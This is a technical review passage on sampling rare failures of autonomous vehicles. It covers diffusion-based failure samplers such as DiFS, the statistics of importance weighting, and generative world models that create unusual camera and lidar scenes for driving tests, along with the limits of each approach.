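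Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise reward. The program chooses the disturbance one time step at a time and loses more reward for less probable choices. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, so it earns the most reward by finding the most probable route to a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, where the results contributed to certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes using it to control a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in the car's measurements. The penalty for a run without a collision was 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The program found crashes by exploiting a known flaw in the driving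 software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. Because the method looks for the single most likely failure, its samples tend to be variations on one crash.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced neural bridge sampling, which splits a small probability into larger factors. For example, one in a million is the product of six factors of one in ten. The method builds a chain of distributions from normal conditions to failure by multiplying p(x) by exp(−β × distance from failure) and raising β at each link. It moves samples along the chain using gradients from the simulator, and estimates the factor for each link. A normalizing flow makes these estimates more accurate by reshaping neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more. In one test, two programs that drove a simulated racing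 car had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one had disastrously low scores about 25 times in a million and the other about 9.5 times. Random sampling with the same number of simulations could not detect this difference. Because the method needs gradients, Sinha and colleagues had to approximate them with a second model for the racing car.

### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

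*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simple family of distributions with a diffusion model. Its method, DiFS, treats the simulator as a black box and needs only a robustness score for each run, not gradients. The score measures how far the run stayed from failure. For a car, the score can be the smallest distance to another vehicle.

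1. The program samples 10,000 disturbances from p(x).
2. It simulates each one and records the robustness.
3. It ranks the runs and sets a threshold, usually at the median, so that half of the runs are at or below it.
4. It trains a diffusion model on these disturbances and their scores. The model learns to generate a disturbance for any robustness it receives as input.
5. It picks target scores at random between the threshold and failure, and the model generates 10,000 new disturbances to match them.
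6. It simulates the new disturbances, adds them to the collection, and tightens the threshold to the median of the new runs.
7. It retrains the model on the more dangerous part of the collection and goes back to step 5. It stops when the threshold reaches failure, which means that at least half of the new runs fail.

Suppose half of the runs in the first batch bring the two cars within 6 metres of each other. The model then generates disturbances for targets such as 5, 2 and 0 metres. It has seen few examples of the harder targets, so it often misses them, but half of the new runs might come within 3 metres. Those closer runs provide better examples for the next round.

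Choosing targets beyond the current threshold saves many rounds. If each round only doubled the share of failures, a problem with a failure probability of 3.6 in a million would take about 17 rounds. DiFS needed about four rounds on such a problem, and about eight when Delecki and colleagues removed the robustness input.

Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS does not weight its samples. The first batch comes from p(x), and the diffusion model has to learn which disturbances are more common at each level of danger. From the second round on, the model trains partly on its own output, so errors in the proportions may build up. The procedure does not guarantee that its samples match the failure distribution. The evidence that they do comes from comparing them with failures found by random sampling.

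### Five test problems

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on a toy problem, three control problems and one driving problem. The last column gives their estimates from random sampling.

| Problem | Numbers per disturbance | What the disturbance changes | Failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | Two random numbers | First beyond ±3, second above 3 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pendulum | 100 | Turning force | Leans more than 30 degrees | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
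| Intersection | 96 | Measured position and velocity of the other car | The cars come too close | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Measured position and tilt | Lands outside the pad | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| F-16 fighter | 1,200 | Measured orientation and rotation | Hits the ground | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first probability is wrong by a factor of ten. Both numbers in the toy problem come from a standard normal distribution, so the exact value is

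P(|x₀| ≥ 3) × P(x₁ ≥ 3) = 0.00270 × 0.00135 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Sinha and colleagues give the same value for the same problem. About 36 failures should occur in the ten million random draws that Delecki and colleagues report, and a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ would give 35. The printed exponent is therefore probably an error, but it does not affect the other problems.

They compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy method that used a mixture of two Gaussians. Each method had 50,000 training simulations for the toy problem and the pendulum, and 100,000 for the others. They then scored 1,000 samples from each method on three measures. The first, the failure rate, is the share of samples that cause a failure. The other two compare the generated failures with 1,000 true ones from random sampling, using a neighbourhood around each true failure that extends to its fifth-nearest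 true failure.

- Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. It is low if a method misses whole types of failure.
- Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated failure falls into, divided by five. It is low if a method produces failures that hardly ever occur, and it can exceed 1.

With 1,000 true failures in each set, even a perfect sampler would have an expected coverage of about 0.97. Each of the five points nearest to a given failure is equally likely to come from either set, so the chance that all five come from the same set as that failure is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

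| Problem | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – | 0.7 |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 9.2 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 | 12.9 |

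On the F-16, DiFS covered the true failures about as well as a second set of true failures did. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than DiFS did, but its failures covered only 3 percent of the true ones, so a tester who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen the wrong method. On the F-16, the failure rate of adaptive stress testing varied by 49 percentage points around an average of 41 percent, so nearly every sample failed in some of the five repeats and almost none failed in others.

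On the toy problem, which has two random numbers, 90 percent of the DiFS samples failed, with a density of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.84. DiFS, which uses a diffusion model, took more than half an hour of computing, while the cross-entropy method took less than a minute.

### How many simulations DiFS saves

After 100,000 training simulations on the F-16, another 1,000 samples yield about 687 failures. To find as many at random, a tester would need

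687 / 0.00011 ≈ 6.2 million simulations,

which is about 60 times as many as the 101,000 that DiFS uses.

The advantage of DiFS over random sampling grows with the number of failures the tester wants. Random sampling finds about 11 failures in 100,000 simulations, so a tester who needs only ten doesn't need to train a model. To find 10,000 failures, DiFS would need about 115,000 simulations and random sampling would need 91 million, roughly 800 times as many. The advantage is also larger when failures are rarer. On the lunar lander, finding 667 failures would take 1.2 billion random simulations, almost 12,000 times as many as with DiFS.

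The saving on the F-16 is smaller when measured in hours. Ten million random simulations took 4.7 days on one processor core, so 6.2 million would take about 70 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for DiFS on a machine with a graphics card. On the intersection, random sampling found about 1,200 failures in 4.2 days, while DiFS took 20 hours. Random simulations are also easy to spread over many processors, and larger generative models take longer to train and to sample from.

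### Intersections with varying starting positions

DiFS learns the failures that can occur from one fixed starting position. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a four-way intersection where positions, speeds and routes vary. The ego vehicle arrives from the south, and one other car arrives from any of the four directions. The diffusion model takes the starting state as an extra input and generates a sequence of measurement errors likely to cause a collision from that state.

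They ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster to find out what the true failures looked like. They trained a separate diffusion model for each direction. The fourth column of the table is the sampler's failure rate divided by the failure rate of the random simulations.

| Other car comes from | Failures per million random runs | Failure rate of the sampler | Gain | Coverage |
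|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 147,000 | 0.80 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 430 | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 170 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 6 | 0.90 |

The gain is very large where failures are rarest. The cross-entropy method found no failures for cars from the south, and its coverage for the other three directions was between 0.24 and 0.48. But 90 hours of training produced a sampler only six times better than chance for cars from the north. In three of the four directions, more than 98 percent of the generated samples did not cause a collision. This may be partly because the other car's behaviour is random, so the same errors can cause a crash in one run and not in the next.

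In a second paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain why they needed four models. They first trained one model for all directions, but failures with cars from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed types of failure that involved cars from other directions.

Given the rates in the table, 87 percent of failures involve a car from the north and 0.2 percent a car from the south if cars come equally often from each direction. A proportional sample of 1,000 failures would include only one or two from the south. A model could leave out failures involving cars from the south and still match the failure distribution closely, even if they were the deadliest crashes. Sampling each direction separately avoids this problem, but the tester has to know in advance how to divide up the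 failures.

### A planner that avoids sampled failures

Wang and colleagues also used the sampler while the car was driving. A diffusion model that removes noise in 1,000 steps is too slow for this, so they trained a second network to produce similar output in a single step. The second network generates 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds, while the diffusion model takes 25 seconds.

At each time step, while the car is still far enough from the junction, the planner generates 200 sequences of measurement errors and simulates what would happen under each. It keeps the 40 runs in which the cars come closest together. Then it calculates a path for the ego vehicle that stays as far as possible from every position the other car takes in those runs. The planner generates new failures at each step and does not learn from earlier ones.

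In 130,000 random simulations, the new planner collided 11 times. The Intelligent Driver Model, the simple driver whose failures the sampler had learned, collided 29 times in the same number of runs. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both drivers failed to reach their destination in time in about 86 percent of runs, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to a driver that usually gets across the junction.

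The faster network also lost some of the variety: its coverage of failures with cars from the north fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The sampler learned which errors make the old driver crash, so it would have to be retrained to find the new planner's own failures.

### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both DiFS and adaptive stress testing to software from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and noise is added to the truck's estimate of that car's position. With this noise, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40 percent of random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 random runs, so its failure probability is below about 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence.

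After 1,000 training runs, DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs, or about 3 percent. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 95 percent of runs and used much less computing time per crash. However, its crashes needed noise that was far less probable, with an average log density of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. The DiFS failures were about as likely as ordinary random noise. Adaptive stress testing also settled into a pattern of first pushing the error to the right, which had no benefit because only a leftward error helps to cause this collision.

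Warner and colleagues checked whether the truck could have braked in time. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, it would have needed to slow at more than 7 metres per second squared, which its brakes cannot do. They count the other five as failures of the planner. That is a small number for about 17 hours of training and testing, but 26 hours of random simulation had found none.

This is much better evidence than a test on a rule-based driver, but it covers only one kind of manoeuvre. Warner and colleagues did make the cut-in 5 metres longer or shorter, and the noise from adaptive stress testing caused a collision in all 200 runs.

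### Why many failures do not give a failure rate

The F-16 fails in 69 percent of the runs that DiFS generates and in 0.011 percent of random ones. The 69 percent measures how often the sampler produces failures, and more training could raise it to 90 percent without any change to the aircraft. To estimate the aircraft's failure rate from these samples, each one must be weighted by p(x)/q(x), which requires knowing its density q(x). A diffusion model does not give this density directly. Delecki and colleagues mention that it could potentially be calculated, but the failure probabilities in their paper come from random sampling.

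Knowing q(x) may not be enough when x contains many numbers. Suppose a sampler shifts each of 1,200 Gaussian numbers by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to notice in any single number. The weights still average 1, but a typical weight is e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, and their variance is about e¹², or 160,000. The estimate then depends on a few enormous weights, and a tester with 1,000 samples will probably draw none of them.

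*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* dealt with this by keeping q close to p. Its search covered roughly 500 numbers, 404 of which described how the other drivers behaved, and the method could move the mean of each of those 404 by at most 0.01. This kept the weights usable, but it also limited how much more often failures could occur under q than under p.

Training the sampler also takes simulation runs, which have to be included in any comparison with random sampling. In one of the paper's experiments, 100,000 runs from the learned sampler gave an estimated failure probability of about 20 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. The standard error for the same number of random runs was 14.1 in a million. But training had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 random runs would have reduced the standard error to about 4.6 in a million. In a second experiment,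 with a driver that used camera images, training took only 20,000 runs and estimation another 50,000. Random sampling would have needed about 177,000 runs to reach the same precision.

Arief and colleagues designed a sampler to measure failure rates. They train a network to recognise dangerous disturbances, search for the most probable dangerous points, and place a Gaussian on each. Because q is a known mixture of Gaussians, the weights are easy to calculate. They tested the sampler on a car with one vehicle cutting in front of it and another following close behind. To estimate the crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 20 percent, they needed 179,000 samples instead of 431,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.4. For a program that reads traffic signs under random pixel noise, the reduction was by a factor of 43.

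A more cautious variant, meant never to underestimate the rate, needed far fewer samples, but its estimates were 5 times too high for the car and 14 times too high for the signs. An overestimate of this size is safe, but it would not help a developer decide which of two good driving systems is better.

### What the noise model assumes

Every probability in these experiments depends on p(x), which is a guess in the driving tests with DiFS and its successors. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise at their intersection so that failures would be frequent enough to study. Their rate of 757 failures per million is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a real car would crash there.

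The noise at each time step is also independent of the noise before it. Suppose a crash happens if the ego vehicle misjudges another car's position by more than 2 standard deviations in the same direction for 20 steps in a row. With independent errors, the probability is 0.023²⁰, or about 10⁻³³. If the error has the same distribution at each step but stays constant for all 20 steps, as it might when the software has misread the shape of a trailer, the probability is 0.023.

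This matters because failures tend to come from lasting errors. In the disturbances that made the lander miss its pad, Delecki and colleagues found patterns of nearly constant offsets in the measured position and tilt. A badly calibrated sensor produces such offsets continuously, but they are extremely rare when the noise is independent.

Warner and colleagues treat p(x) as an upper limit on errors that a sensor has to meet, without claiming that it models real noise. The errors grow with distance, and at 50 metres their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. But this limit does not cover how long errors last, and a smaller error that persists could be more dangerous than a larger one that changes at every step.

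Software with a mathematical proof of safety can still fail if the proof's assumptions change slightly. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller that drives a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller always succeeds from a range of starting positions if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

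The driving tests at intersections are also very simple, with two vehicles, a driver that follows fixed rules, and no pedestrians or cyclists. The ego vehicle brakes or accelerates along a set path, and the disturbances affect only its measurements. The other car never behaves unusually to cause a crash. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event simulation more generally for relying on simplified random models or coarse latent variables, which can make the traffic less realistic. It instead searches through the trajectories of all road users and penalises departures from normal traffic.

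A traffic model would be a more realistic p(x) than independent Gaussian noise, and the motorway tests in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing* used one. However, the failure distribution then depends on the probability the model assigns to rare behaviour, such as a driver braking hard on an empty motorway, which it may have estimated from two or three recordings or from none. An error in that probability changes both the failure rate and the proportions of different failures. The samples can still uncover real faults, but engineers could repair them in the wrong order.

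## Generating rare camera and lidar scenes

A tester who adds noise to a car's measurements decides in advance what perception errors look like, but real errors come from what is in front of the sensors. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road in a dinosaur costume. A simulator that works with motions alone gives the planner a list of road users that includes the pedestrian in the right place, so the car stops. On a real road, the perception software first has to find the pedestrian in camera images and lidar points. If it doesn't, the pedestrian is missing from the planner's list and the car drives on.

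Motion-level tests can't reveal this failure, because the simulator gives the planner the list of objects that the perception software would normally produce. A tester can delete the pedestrian from the list to see how the planner behaves after a missed detection, but this doesn't show which costumes, lighting or weather cause one. Finding those conditions requires a simulator that generates the sensor data, including data for scenes that the car's developers have never recorded.

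### Repainting a simulator's images

One approach is to keep an ordinary game-engine simulator and change its camera images. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, placed diffusion models between the simulator and the driving system. The simulator still calculates the car's motion and detects collisions. The driving system receives an image of the same road in, for example, a dust storm, and its steering command goes back to the simulator. They compared three methods:

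- In instruction editing, the model receives the image and a command, such as to change the season to autumn. It can alter any pixel, including the road.
- In inpainting, the simulator marks which pixels show the road. The model keeps those and paints everything else from a text description.
- Inpainting with refinement adds some noise to the inpainted image. A second diffusion model removes it, guided by the outlines in the original image. This blends the old road into its new surroundings, but it can also change the road's shape.

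If repainting makes a bend look like a straight road, a lane-keeping system will drive off it because of the error in the image. Baresi and colleagues therefore added a validity check. A separate network marks the road in the original and repainted images, and the program discards the repainted image if the similarity between the two road shapes is below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. About 52 percent of images from instruction editing passed, compared with 88 percent from inpainting with refinement and over 99 percent from plain inpainting, which copies the road unchanged.

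Baresi and colleagues also asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, and the participants reached a clear verdict on 87. The check had wrongly accepted three of these, which the researchers report as an error of 3 percent. But the road had changed in only 23 of the 87 pairs, so the check missed 13 percent of the changed roads. It also rejected a quarter of the pairs in which the road was the same.

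### Six hundred failures

The diffusion models took about one to two seconds per image and could render consecutive frames inconsistently, so Baresi and colleagues trained faster networks on the diffusion models' output and used those for the driving tests. They tested four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with each of the three methods, for a total of 108 simulations. They counted leaving the lane or hitting an obstacle as a failure.

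They sorted the conditions by how much the images differed from the driving systems' training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the most familiar and caused 69 failures. Autumn, desert and winter caused 168, and dust storms, forests and night caused 363. The total of 600 is about 20 times the 31 failures that occurred in the simulator's own weather and lighting.

| Method | Images that passed the check | Failures in 36 simulations | Realism in a human survey |
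|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 52% | 411 | Lowest |
| Inpainting | Over 99% | 97 | Middle |
| Inpainting with refinement | 88% | 92 | Highest |

More than two thirds of the failures came from the images that people found least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may mislead a driving system even when the road has the right shape. The factor of 20 also compares total failures, not failures per run. If the 31 failures came from 20 runs, for example, the rate would be about 1.6 per run, compared with 2.6 for the two more realistic methods. The repainted images would still produce more failures per run, but far fewer than 20 times as many.

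After further training on a mix of original and repainted images, the systems made 35 percent fewer errors on average in the simulator's own conditions.

In a smaller test, Baresi and colleagues used the CARLA simulator and InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and lidar. InterFuser committed no offences in ten city scenarios with the original images, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with repainted ones. The validity check now covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, but it still compared only their shapes. The fast network redraws the whole image, so it could turn a red lamp grey without failing the check. It may therefore have caused some of the 25 red-light offences.

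Repainting changes a scene's surroundings but not its events. For example, it can't test whether the ego vehicle avoids a runaway horse if the simulator has no model of one.

### Elephants from a video model

A world model can add the horse, because it generates the whole scene. Waymo introduced its model in February 2026 and gives engineers three ways to control it. They can change the car's driving actions in a recorded encounter where it yielded, to find out whether it could safely have gone first. They can edit the scene layout, which includes the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users. They can also use language to change the weather or the time of day, or to request an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

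Genie 3, the underlying video model, learned from footage without laser measurements. Waymo trained it further to use what it had learned from two-dimensional video to generate the three-dimensional output of Waymo's own lidar sensors. Waymo gives no details of this training. Presumably, the model learns from ordinary recordings how the appearance of cars, walls and people relates to the lidar points they produce, then applies the same relationship to an elephant. The result can look convincing in a 3D viewer, but Waymo probably has few real lidar recordings of elephants to compare it with.

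The elephants and tornadoes come from this broad video training, not from logs of normal driving. A model trained only on driving logs can generate shorter gaps, harder braking and new combinations of familiar things, but it can't generate a recognisable elephant at any temperature if the logs contain none. Density methods that use such a model therefore can't produce every outlier, and developers have to get the missing content from another source.

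Doing so makes it harder to judge how likely a scene is. The number of elephants in a video collection is almost useless for estimating how many a taxi in Phoenix will meet. Generated animals may also behave as they do in wildlife films, where usually no car is approaching them.

Other developers also start from general video. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns from varied video before it specialises in driving, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated tigers and horses on the road. Driving logs contain too few crashes, so for *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the developers made crash videos in game engines by disturbing the driving of the ego vehicle or a car next to it. They also took 10,000 real driving clips, added new hazards to their descriptions, and used a video generator to produce the altered scenes, after which people removed the poor ones. These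 videos give the model examples of collisions, but the model may also learn the errors that the game engines and video generator make in depicting them.

Waymo has published videos and interactive lidar scenes from its model. It has not published how often its driving system failed in them, how many of those failures were genuine, or any measure of how realistic the sensor data are. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which covers another world model for driving, mentions that road testers noticed better driving after training in the model, but gives no road-test figures.

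### Closed-loop measurements

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that NVIDIA made by further training Cosmos, its general video model, on 21,000 hours of driving. A separate simulator tracks all the road users and draws them as boxes on a map. OmniDreams generates camera images from the map, a text description and the previous frames.

NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 recorded scenes, for 20 seconds each, both in OmniDreams and in reconstructions of the real scenes. The ranking of the systems by collisions and departures from the road was the same in both. This was a fairly easy test, because three of the four were the same system with four, two or one cameras, and NVIDIA had built the fourth from OmniDreams. NVIDIA also counted incidents only while the ego vehicle was within 4 metres of its recorded path. The comparison is evidence that OmniDreams can reproduce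 recorded traffic well enough to compare driving systems, but it doesn't test rare scenes.

In a separate comparison, images from OmniDreams degraded much less away from the recorded path than reconstructed ones did. However, they get worse as a run goes on. NVIDIA measured this with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower for more realistic ones. It rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five. Before NVIDIA extended the training to longer videos, it had risen from 109 to 409. A rare event that needs a long build-up will therefore happen when the images are least realistic.

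Xiaomi made a more direct comparison by running six versions of its driving software in the generated world and in real cars, then ranking them on dangerous lane changes and late braking. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts faults while the other rewards good driving. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.98. The match is encouraging, but it may not extend to very rare failures, because these faults were common enough to show up in ordinary road tests.

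### Scenes written by a language model

A tester still has to think of a rare scenario before asking a model to generate it. *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models* (Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to come up with the scenarios instead. The model generated a tree of unusual situations, in which each path from the root to a leaf describes one type of scenario. Some involve the surroundings, such as dense fog or a fallen tree, and others involve another road user, such as a deer running into the road.

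A second language model then proposed more scenarios. For each one, the first model had to find a matching branch or change the tree to include it. After 100 rounds, the tree had grown from 40 nodes to 77. Its scenarios included a surprise police checkpoint and a rush hour in which all the traffic lights in a district fail.

Aasi and colleagues next built the scenes in CARLA. CARLA lacked the objects for many of them, so they had to cut the tree to 22 nodes and 13 paths. GPT-4o wrote ten descriptions for each path, or 130 in total. Another language model then chose the map, the weather, and the positions and movements of the objects.

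To measure how unusual the scenarios were, Aasi and colleagues compared their descriptions with descriptions of ordinary scenes from nuScenes. Ordinary scenes had an average similarity of 0.95 to their closest match, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.69 for scenarios from the full tree and 0.77 for those that CARLA could build, so cutting the tree also made the scenarios less unusual on average. The measure depends on wording as well as events, so a common scene described in an unusual style would also get a low similarity. It may therefore be unreliable for removing scenarios that are too improbable, a use they suggest.

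They tested three language models that accept images, rather than a complete driving system. They showed each model three still frames from each simulation and asked what was unusual and which action would be safe. The best model, GPT-4o, recognised the unusual element in 85 percent of cases but chose a safe action in only 66 percent. All three models often missed cars driving the wrong way, perhaps because three still frames contain little information about motion. Much stronger models exist now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The cut from 77 nodes to 22 is more instructive because it shows how much a library of hand-built objects can restrict a test.

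### Corner cases modelled on crash tests

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Gen-NCAP*, avoid this restriction by generating the objects too. They took the idea for their scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and rates their safety. Starting from 47 nuScenes clips, they made 300 scenarios of eight types in five steps:

1. An image generator draws an object from a text description, such as a white car, and a second model turns the picture into a 3D object.
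2. GPT-4o chooses a realistic size, because generated objects often have the wrong one.
3. GPT-4o also receives a camera image and the positions of everything nearby, and plots a path for the object that creates the requested danger.
4. The simulator places the object in a 3D reconstruction of the recorded street.
5. As the ego vehicle drives, a video diffusion model repairs each new image before the driving system receives it.

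Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end driving systems. Their severity score is 100 if there is no collision and

100 / (1 + k × s × v)

if there is one. Here v is the ego vehicle's speed at impact, s is the volume of the object it hits, and k is a weight for the type of object. A pedestrian has a much smaller volume than a car, so the score depends heavily on the choice of k.

| Driving system | Collision rate | Severity score (higher is better) |
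|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.0% | 27.5 |
| VAD | 85.3% | 39.4 |
| UniAD | 86.3% | 31.5 |
| SparseDrive | 87.6% | 26.0 |

The collision rates of the best and worst systems differ by only about eight crashes in 300. The severity scores differ more, and VAD is clearly ahead. But a collision rate of 85 percent doesn't show how many of the crashes a competent driver could have avoided, or how many would have happened on the same reconstructed street without the added object.

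Training on some of the generated data also reduced VAD's collision rate on another benchmark from 90 to 85 percent.

The repair step deals with two common faults. An inserted car often doesn't match the background, and the reconstructed street is blurry away from the recorded path. The repair lowered the Fréchet distance from 78 to 48 for single images and from 952 to 817 for video. An older repair tool did nearly as well on single images (53) but raised the video distance to 1,113. A driving system that tracks objects from one frame to the next could have more trouble with images repaired by the older tool than with the unrepaired ones.

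Li and colleagues also checked whether generated images change a driving system's plans. Over three seconds, UniAD's planned path had an average error of 1.16 metres with real images and 1.22 metres with generated ones. For VAD, the errors were 1.01 and 1.03 metres. These average differences are small, but the plan could still have changed completely in a few scenes.

### Objects that change or vanish

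Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *World model-based long-tail and scenario-specific generation for autonomous driving*, list hallucinations and errors that build up over many steps among the open problems. If a van suddenly appears 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, it causes a crash that no driving system could prevent, so the failure is false. Generation errors can also hide a real failure, for example when a pedestrian fades from the images just before the car would have hit them.

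Generated images are particularly likely to disagree with the simulator's map when they contain rare objects. When NVIDIA's researchers edited an unusual object into the first frame, the map had no box for it, and this contradiction often caused OmniDreams to produce visual faults and inconsistent motion. They trained another version with some of the boxes removed at random, so that it learned to keep objects in the scene without them. This improves the images, but the object still has no box. If the simulator uses the boxes to detect collisions, the ego vehicle can drive straight through a generated cow without the simulator recording a failure.

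*WorldLens* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether generated road users remain recognisable. For each pedestrian, the score is a classifier's average confidence across a series of frames. A pedestrian who disappears for three frames out of thirty would lose only about a tenth of the score, even if the car passes through them during those frames. A person in a dinosaur costume might score badly however well the model draws them, because the classifier was trained on ordinary pedestrians.

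### Wrong physics and late reactions

Many systems generate only the images and leave the ego vehicle's motion to a conventional simulator. Baresi and colleagues prefer this arrangement because a purely learned simulator can simulate collisions incorrectly and produce false failures. However, changing the image doesn't automatically change the physics, so they excluded conditions such as heavy snow, in which the correct steering would be different.

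A text prompt for snow can cause the same problem in a world model. A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 16 metres on a dry road if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. On snow, where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres. If the tester changes the picture but not the friction, a driving system that brakes far too late for snow will pass the test.

A simulator can cause false failures by limiting how often a driving system can replan. In NVIDIA's comparison, OmniDreams generated 533 milliseconds of video at a time, and the driving systems could make a new plan only once in each interval. At 20 metres per second, a car travels almost 11 metres in that time. A system that normally replans ten times a second could therefore hit a child in simulation whom it would have avoided on the road.

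### Cameras and lidar that disagree

In their CARLA tests, Baresi and colleagues repainted the camera images but left the lidar data unchanged. They argue that the two still match because the road and the objects on it keep their shapes. This works for a change of city, but real dust also scatters laser light. In a repainted dust storm, InterFuser still received clear lidar data, so the test could miss a failure that would occur if both sensors got worse. A test can also produce a false failure if a world model draws an animal in the camera image but leaves it out of the lidar data. The driving system may then rely on the lidar and drive on, although real lidar would have detected the animal.

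*Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a model that generates data for ten cameras and four lidar sensors together. The model starts from a single layout of roads and road users, drawn from each sensor's position. It shares information between sensors with overlapping views and records, for each pixel or laser measurement, the direction in which the sensor was pointing. This helps it match the same car across sensors. When prompted for rain, the model generates sparser lidar returns from the wet road, as happens in reality.

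Baidu compared the generated lidar points with real ones from the same moment. They differed by an average of 0.33 metres in the fast version of the model and 0.28 metres in the slower one. This average is a poor measure of how accurately the model generates small objects. If 50 of 100,000 points belong to a child and each is wrong by 2 metres, those errors add only 1 millimetre to the average.

*Apollo World* also has a safeguard that could hide failures. Before another road user moves, the program checks, among other things, whether the move would cause a collision or take that road user off the road. If the move fails a check, a conventional planner tries to find a safer one. This keeps the traffic orderly, but it can remove the reckless driving that the tester wants to include. The developers can switch the safeguard off.

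### When most of the failures are false

Even rare faults in the generated sensor data matter when the driving system is good. Suppose the system really fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, while these faults cause a crash in 1 of every 1,000. About ten of every eleven crashes are then false, and engineers have to examine all eleven to find the real one. If they make the driving system ten times safer and keep the same generator, they will have to examine about 101 crashes to find a real one.

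## The computing cost of large generative models

Every generated scenario takes computing time, whether or not it contains a failure. The amount depends mainly on how many numbers the model has to generate and how many times its neural network has to run to generate them.

Take a scenario that lasts 20 seconds, at ten frames a second. If a traffic model describes each of 20 road users by two controls, such as acceleration and yaw rate, it generates

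200 × 20 × 2 = 8,000 numbers.

A world model that draws the images for eight full-HD colour cameras generates

200 × 8 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 ≈ 10 billion numbers,

more than a million times as many. The difference in cost is smaller than that, because neighbouring pixels are mostly alike and models compress them, but camera images still need far more computing than motions.

The computation needed for each pass, or run of the network, also depends on how the model represents the scene. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) explains that some traffic models encode the surroundings separately from each road user's point of view, so the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of road users. The paper's model encodes the whole map once and reuses the result in later steps.

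### Forty million passes

In a closed loop, the model has to plan again whenever the ego vehicle may have done something new. Rahmani and colleagues name computing cost as the main challenge for diffusion-based traffic simulators. The cost of generating the scenarios for a test campaign is

scenarios × planning cycles × sampling steps × cost per pass,

plus the cost of guidance. Suppose a tester wants 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds and the model replans twice a second, which makes 40 planning cycles per scenario. A diffusion model with 100 denoising steps needs

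10,000 × 40 × 100 = 40 million passes.

A model that generates its output in one step needs 400,000.

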